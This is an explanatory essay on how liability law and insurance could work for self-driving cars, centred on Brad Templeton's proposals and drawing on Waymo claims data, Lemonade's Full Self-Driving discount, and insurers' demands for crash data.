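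In 2018 a self-driving bill in the US Senate included a clause on arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Templeton "sort of" agreed with the idea but thought it "a little early". He preferred to let Waymo, GM and Uber pay for some expensive cases first, since they could afford it. A commenter doubted that Congress could force arbitration on people who had never agreed to it, such as pedestrians.

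No-fault insurance like New Zealand's would go further. Templeton thinks such a system could be very good for robocars, as long as they lowered the accident rate, because nobody would have a legal reason for costly arguments over the software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, suggests a similar plan as a fallback, based on the American law that uses a small tax on vaccines to compensate the few children they harm. Like Templeton, the center would rely on ordinary lawsuits first.

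Waiting is sensible, because a cap written today would be based on very few cases. If a no-fault fund taxed every vendor the same amount per car, a vendor whose cars crashed often would pay no more per car than a careful rival. To preserve the incentive to prevent crashes, the fund would have to charge vendors by their crash records. A cap also weakens that incentive, but to a lesser degree.

### How liability makes vendors careful

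Templeton thinks pressure from lawsuits does more for car safety than regulation does. Carmakers sold seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes for years before any rule required them. In his 2016 Robohub column, he called most carmakers "safety paranoid" and attributed this to their fear of lawsuits and recalls.

Templeton treats General Motors' faulty ignition switch as an exception, which he attributes to the price of the repair. If a part will kill one person for every million cars and replacing it costs $100 a car, the company would have to spend $100 million to prevent one death, and it may expect to pay far less than that in damages. A software fix costs almost nothing to send out, so he thinks a company would be crazy to hold it back.

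Writing and testing the fix still takes time and money, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests. Templeton thinks robocars could not survive as a business if the whole fleet stopped several times a year to wait for fixes, so a vendor may have to keep its cars on the road with a known fault. Evidence that the vendor knew about the fault would help a plaintiff's lawyer.

Liability can push vendors to make safer cars even if, as Templeton says, car buyers pay for crashes in the end, because a vendor can pass on only the costs its competitors also have. Imagine two vendors with similar cars, one with liability costs of 3 cents a mile and the other with 9. Over 12,000 miles a year, the difference is $720 per car. The second vendor can't charge buyers that much more without losing them to the first, so its shareholders pay until it makes the car safer. This works less well where one company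 has the market to itself, or where every company's cars are equally dangerous.

### Doubling the damages for a while

In the same column, Templeton proposed using liability to put off early safety regulation. Regulators were starting to write rules for robocars 10 to 20 years sooner than usual for car technology. He thought early rules would slow a technology that could save many lives, and that established companies would welcome rules based on what they already did.

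Under his plan, a vendor whose system was at fault would owe double what a human driver would owe for a similar crash. Cars that crashed as often as people do would cost the vendor 12 cents a mile in damages instead of 6. The vendor would have to halve the crash rate to get back to 6 cents, and the public would know that it was held to a higher standard. Injured people, including the car's own passengers, would receive twice the usual compensation. The extra damages would shrink and then disappear, which he guessed might take about a decade.

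This is an odd proposal from someone who had written a year earlier that American liability law might already be "too strong". He meant it partly as a political bargain, to calm people who were afraid of robots. It also fits his fear of inflated awards, because he sets the damages at twice the human level, not twice what a jury would award against a robocar. If courts followed that literally, the rule would cap damages as well as penalize robocar crashes. In his first example, each crash would cost twice as much as a human driver's instead of four times as much, and the total would fall from 8 cents a mile to 4.

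But Templeton leaves punitive damages for willful negligence out of the rule, and those were his main worry in 2012. A plaintiff who could get double compensation without much argument might accept it, or might still go to trial hoping for much more. Courts would also need to decide what a human driver "would owe". If a driver with a small insurance policy causes a million-dollar injury, the victim may collect very little, and twice that could still be less than her losses. Doubling the losses themselves would give her $2 million.

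The rule would be hardest on small companies, which is one reason Templeton wanted it to end. He also says that tinkerers fear lawsuits least because they have little to lose. Doubling damages that they already cannot pay would not make them more careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but Templeton objects to large insurance bonds because they keep small developers out. Changing Lanes argues that a small firm can insure itself against predictable liability more easily than against a jury that might award $200 million. A fixed doubling would be predictable, but the firm would still face the risk of a large jury award.

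By December 2018 Templeton was making a narrower suggestion, that vendors might pay more for harm to bystanders, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and less for harm to people who had chosen to ride. That seems fairer, since a pedestrian gets none of the benefit of the trip, although it would weaken the vendor's reason to protect its passengers.

### Whether the incentive is strong enough

John Villasenor would probably see no need for the doubling. In his 2014 paper for Brookings, he argued that half a century of product liability cases already gives vendors "a very strong set of incentives" to make robocars safe. Courts often ask whether another design would have reduced the risk without costing too much or making the product less useful. A company that expects this question has a reason to ask it before selling the car. Villasenor also opposed broad new laws to protect vendors.

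History partly supports him. Changing Lanes cites Bryant Walker Smith, who observed that people in 1993 expected systems such as adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable unless the law limited damages, and that 25 years of sales proved them wrong. But a human was driving those cars and took most of the blame for their crashes, so their record is weak evidence about what happens when the vendor is the driver.

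Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, doubts that insurance costs will make vendors safe enough. If a car costs a dollar a mile to run and insurance is 5 cents of that, perfect safety would save the company 5 percent, and a company racing to win a new market has bigger concerns. He adds that premiums cover both injuries and property damage, so they can be low even for a dangerous vehicle. American motorcyclists die nearly 27 times as often per mile as people in cars, yet their insurance costs about half as much because, he says, motorcycles are cheaper to repair.

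The motorcycle comparison is less worrying for robocars than it sounds, because a robocar passenger's family can sue the vendor, while a motorcyclist who kills himself has no one to claim from. But Templeton's own figures support Koopman's main point. Insurance covers 6 of the 29 cents that crashes cost society per mile, so a vendor that pays only the insured cost has too little reason to prevent the rest. This gap is a better argument for doubling damages than the one Templeton gave, though doubling the 6 cents to 12 would still cover less than half of the harm.

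Koopman's 2023 blog post *A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* nonetheless suggests that state liability law might be the way out of a regulatory "hot mess", although regulators would still have to deal with the technology directly in the long term. Cruise's experience suggests that regulators matter too. GM had already lost more than $10 billion on Cruise, so a $10 million settlement was a small expense. GM closed Cruise in December 2024. Changing Lanes blames Cruise's downfall on its lack of candor with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which damaged its reputation and slowed its development.

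## How insurance changes when the vendor is the driver

If the vendor answers for its software's crashes, a car that people sometimes drive themselves needs insurance for two drivers. The arrangement that Templeton proposed in his 2015 Robohub column would work like this:

1. The vendor self-insures, setting money aside for the crashes it expects its software to cause.
2. It buys reinsurance, which pays for very large losses, or it buys a product liability policy.
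3. It adds the expected cost to the price of the car, or to the fare if the car is a taxi.
4. Anyone who also drives the car buys traditional insurance and pays for it by the mile, which Templeton calls "pay as you drive".

Self-insurance suits a large company better than a small one. Suppose crashes caused by its software cost a vendor 3 cents a mile and each car travels 12,000 miles a year. A vendor with 100,000 cars would set aside $36 million a year, so a single $10 million claim would hurt but not ruin it. With only 1,000 cars, a vendor would set aside $360,000 a year, and the same claim would use up almost 28 years of savings. The smaller vendor would have to pay an insurer or reinsurer to carry that risk.

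States also set minimum levels of liability cover for self-driving cars. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) counts 38 states with rules on this cover, and the minimums range from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. California's minimum is about half of what Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian its robotaxi dragged.

Templeton had predicted a simpler arrangement in 2012, when he wrote in the comments under *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars* that the insurance sold with a more complete robocar would cover both the car's driving and its owner's. A single policy helps when a car crashes seconds after asking the driver to take over, because the injured person can claim without first establishing who was driving. With two policies, each insurer has a reason to say the other's driver was in control. But a vendor that insures both has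 to price the driving of every customer, including those with terrible records. Under the 2015 version, that work stays with insurers, who already know how to do it.

### A $30,000 car or a $25,000 car

Templeton expects buyers to resist paying for insurance in the price of the car, and he calls this irrational. He compares a $30,000 car that includes insurance with a $25,000 car whose owner pays $800 a year in premiums. The buyer recovers the extra $5,000 after 6.25 years, ignoring interest, or after seven to eight years at 5 percent interest. Many cars last much longer than that, so the $30,000 car is the better deal over its whole life.

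Some of that reluctance seems reasonable. A buyer who sells the car after four years has prepaid $5,000 to avoid $3,200 in premiums, so she saves money only if the next owner pays enough extra for the remaining coverage. She also has to trust that the vendor will stay in business, and Cruise lasted only about a year after its worst crash.

A flat price also doesn't account for how far people drive. At the 6 cents a mile that Templeton uses for human driving, $5,000 pays for about 83,000 miles. Someone who drives 25,000 miles a year would use that up in a little over three years, while someone who drives 6,000 would take almost 14 years to do so.

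Templeton proposes that vendors charge by the year or by the mile, because buyers can easily compare such a fee with an insurance premium. A per-mile fee would also stop light users from subsidizing heavy ones, and nobody would have to pay years in advance. Tesla's monthly fee for the Cybercab is the kind of charge he expected, but it doesn't include the coverage he thought it would pay for.

### California's Proposition 103

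In 2012 Templeton complained that California law could stop insurers from passing on the savings from a safer car. Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires insurers to base car premiums mainly on driving record, miles driven and years of experience, in that order. The type of car has to count for less than any of these. Templeton thought this made it very hard to sell very cheap insurance for a robocar, and almost impossible when the buyer was a bad driver who wanted one because her own driving had become so expensive to insure.

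He also saw that the rule would be hard to change. To amend it, the legislature needs a two-thirds vote, and a court has to agree that the amendment fits the purpose of the original measure. Templeton hoped that a court would accept cheaper insurance for safer cars as something the voters wanted. (*Anatomy of a Robocar Accident* attributes the rule to California's constitution, but Proposition 103 is a statute.) The ranking was still law in 2025.

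Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote the measure, founded the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The group defends the measure because it ties premiums to how people drive and makes insurers justify their rates to the state before charging them. That review could help robocar owners, because an insurer will find it harder to justify the old price if their cars cause fewer claims.

The first factor on California's list, the owner's driving record, makes little sense for a car that drives itself, because her speeding tickets don't show how well the software drives. Templeton's model removes much of this difficulty because the vendor covers the software's miles and the owner's policy covers only her own driving, so an insurer should look at her record. Mileage is the second factor, so per-mile insurance fits the law quite well. The ranking applies only to policies that households buy for private cars,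 not to robotaxi fleets. It remains an obstacle for owners who have to insure the software themselves, as Cybercab buyers do.

### Waymo's insurance claims

Templeton expects insurance to become cheaper because robocars will cause fewer and milder crashes. Waymo has the longest record for testing this prediction. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) summarizes its research with Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers. The two companies counted the liability claims from 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove by themselves in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They then estimated how many claims human drivers would have produced over the same distance, using Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

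| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo did almost as well when compared with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, with features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries.

Liability claims are a good measure for this purpose because they exclude most crashes that someone else caused and count what a vendor would have to pay for. But the injury figure is based on only two claims. By the usual statistical test, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as about seven injury claims over that distance, which would still be a reduction of more than 70 percent. Both claims were also still open, so their final cost was unknown.

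Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo commissioned the study, while Waymo presents it as joint research. Either way, Waymo had an interest in the result, and a reinsurer may want robotaxi companies as customers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study is more independent. It found a 68 percent reduction in crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. This reduction is probably smaller than the Waymo study's because the IIHS counts crashes regardless of fault. Crashes with injuries fell by 81 percent. Both studies support Templeton's expectation about the number of crashes.

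Robotaxis have fewer claims, but they are not yet cheap to insure. Fortune also reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that the cost of insuring self-driving cars will fall from about 50 cents a mile in 2025 to 23 cents in 2040. Even the 2040 figure is almost four times Templeton's 6 cents. The two estimates probably don't cover the same things, since commercial fleets usually carry much more liability insurance than a family does, and robotaxis have expensive sensors that a minor bump can break. But a vendor that budgeted 6 cents a mile or less would be taking a considerable risk.

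### Half-price miles for Tesla drivers

In *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, Templeton suggested letting insurers sell one plan for the miles a person drives and another for the miles the car drives. The insurer Lemonade began selling a similar plan in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that Lemonade charges about 50 percent less per mile while Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system, is on. It started in Arizona and planned to add Oregon in February. If ordinary miles cost 6 cents and an owner used FSD for 7,000 of the 10,000 miles she drove in a year, she would pay $390 instead of $600, leaving aside any fixed charge.

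Lemonade has adopted Templeton's pricing but not his division of liability. The owner buys the policy, and it still pays when she is liable for a crash while FSD is on. Tesla's manual, which Changing Lanes quotes, tells drivers they are responsible for the car's speed and control "at all times", which is consistent with Templeton's view of driver assistance.

Lemonade supports its 50 percent discount with Tesla's own safety data, including a claim of seven times fewer major collisions with FSD. That would be a reduction of about 86 percent, so the discount is fairly cautious. It may be smaller partly because premiums also cover theft, hail and other losses that don't depend on who is driving. According to the announcement quoted in *When Insurance Admits AI is Safer Than People*, Lemonade expects to cut the rate further as Tesla updates the software.

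Tesla's figures are for a human and software driving together. The human takes over when the software gets into trouble, and may switch it on mainly where driving is easy. These effects don't matter much to Lemonade, which insures the human and software together, but they would matter a great deal to anyone who used the same figures to price insurance for a Cybercab, in which nobody can take over.

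### Why other insurers want more data

Much of the industry is more hesitant. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wants credible data on the frequency, severity, cost and causes of self-driving car crashes before insurers charge different rates for automated miles.

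Templeton wrote in 2015 that insurers' actuaries, the statisticians who set prices, already understood the cost of ordinary crashes very well. But that knowledge comes from huge numbers of human drivers, who change slowly. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) explains why software is harder to price. More than 90 percent of the Waymo miles in Jang's data come from three metropolitan areas, so they may be a poor guide to a city with different streets and weather. Each software release can also change how the car drives, which makes last year's record less useful.

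Actuaries have a standard way to deal with a short record. They blend a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the city's record grows and as the real differences between cities increase. Jang applies a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, and gets values of Z from 0.12 to 0.46. With those values, the simple formula would give a city whose cars crashed at half the average rate a discount of only 6 to 23 percent. The differences between cities may be large. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco.

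Crash reports are also a poor substitute for insurance claims. Jang's data contain about 5.6 crashes per million miles, roughly 13 times the rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study. The two datasets cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from crashes that were minor or someone else's fault. An insurer that used the reports without adjusting them would charge far too much. It could not calculate a crash rate for vendors other than Waymo, because no other company discloses its driverless mileage, according to IIHS.

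Insurers want Congress to help them get data about self-driving cars. In a July 2026 presentation, APCIA (2026), a trade group for property and casualty insurers, said its members need to identify which driving systems and software a car has. It wants owners to be able to share their cars' data with insurers. Insurance Journal (2026) lists bills supported by APCIA and another trade group, NAMIC, including one that would require companies to report on the safety of their self-driving cars. NAMIC says the law does not clearly establish who owns the data or who may see it. Insurers want such data both to set accurate prices and to compete with vendors that insure their own cars.

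The shortage of data is a good argument for Templeton's model. A vendor has the mileage and crash logs, and it knows what it changed in each release. An outside insurer without this information has to guess or charge extra for its uncertainty. A small vendor benefits less, because it may have too few miles to know its own crash rate and too little money to survive misjudging it.

Even a large vendor faces a risk that ordinary car insurers largely avoid, because a bad software update could affect its whole fleet on the same day. When one human driver looks down at her phone, other drivers are no more likely to crash, so an insurer with a million customers can predict its total claims quite closely. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* describes a milder fleet-wide problem from December 2025, when a blackout in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights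 and overloaded Waymo's software, and its taxis caused gridlock. Reinsurance therefore matters in Templeton's plan, and reinsurers will want to know how many cars the same fault could affect.

### Waymo's arrangement with Allianz

In September 2026 Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that the two companies will develop fleet, general liability and product liability insurance, starting in Germany. Waymo plans to open its service in Munich at the end of 2027. The companies will also work on handling claims digitally and study crashes together, which may give Allianz some of the data that American insurers are asking for.

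This is close to what Templeton described. Waymo arranges the insurance, and the cost presumably goes into the fare. It's unclear from the announcement how much of each loss Waymo will pay itself, so Allianz might take most of the risk or only the largest claims. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, treats liability as a question the law settled centuries ago and seems as impatient with it as Templeton is.

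Allianz does not accept Templeton's answer for cars in general. In *Liability and Safety*, Trüstedt, who heads the group's property and casualty business, rejects moving liability from the owner to the manufacturer and wants to keep the German system, in which the owner's insurer pays first and can then claim from the software maker. Allianz sells insurance to car owners and would lose business if vendors took on the liability, but the German system's quick payment does help injured people.

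The disagreement matters mainly for robocars that families buy, because the owner and vendor of a Waymo taxi are the same company. Templeton's model could give the injured person the same quick payment if the law made the vendor's insurer pay without proof of a defect. Under Trüstedt's system, the vendor pays for its mistakes only if the owner's insurer then makes a second claim. For a dented door, that claim may cost more than it recovers, in which case car owners would pay for the vendor's error through their premiums.
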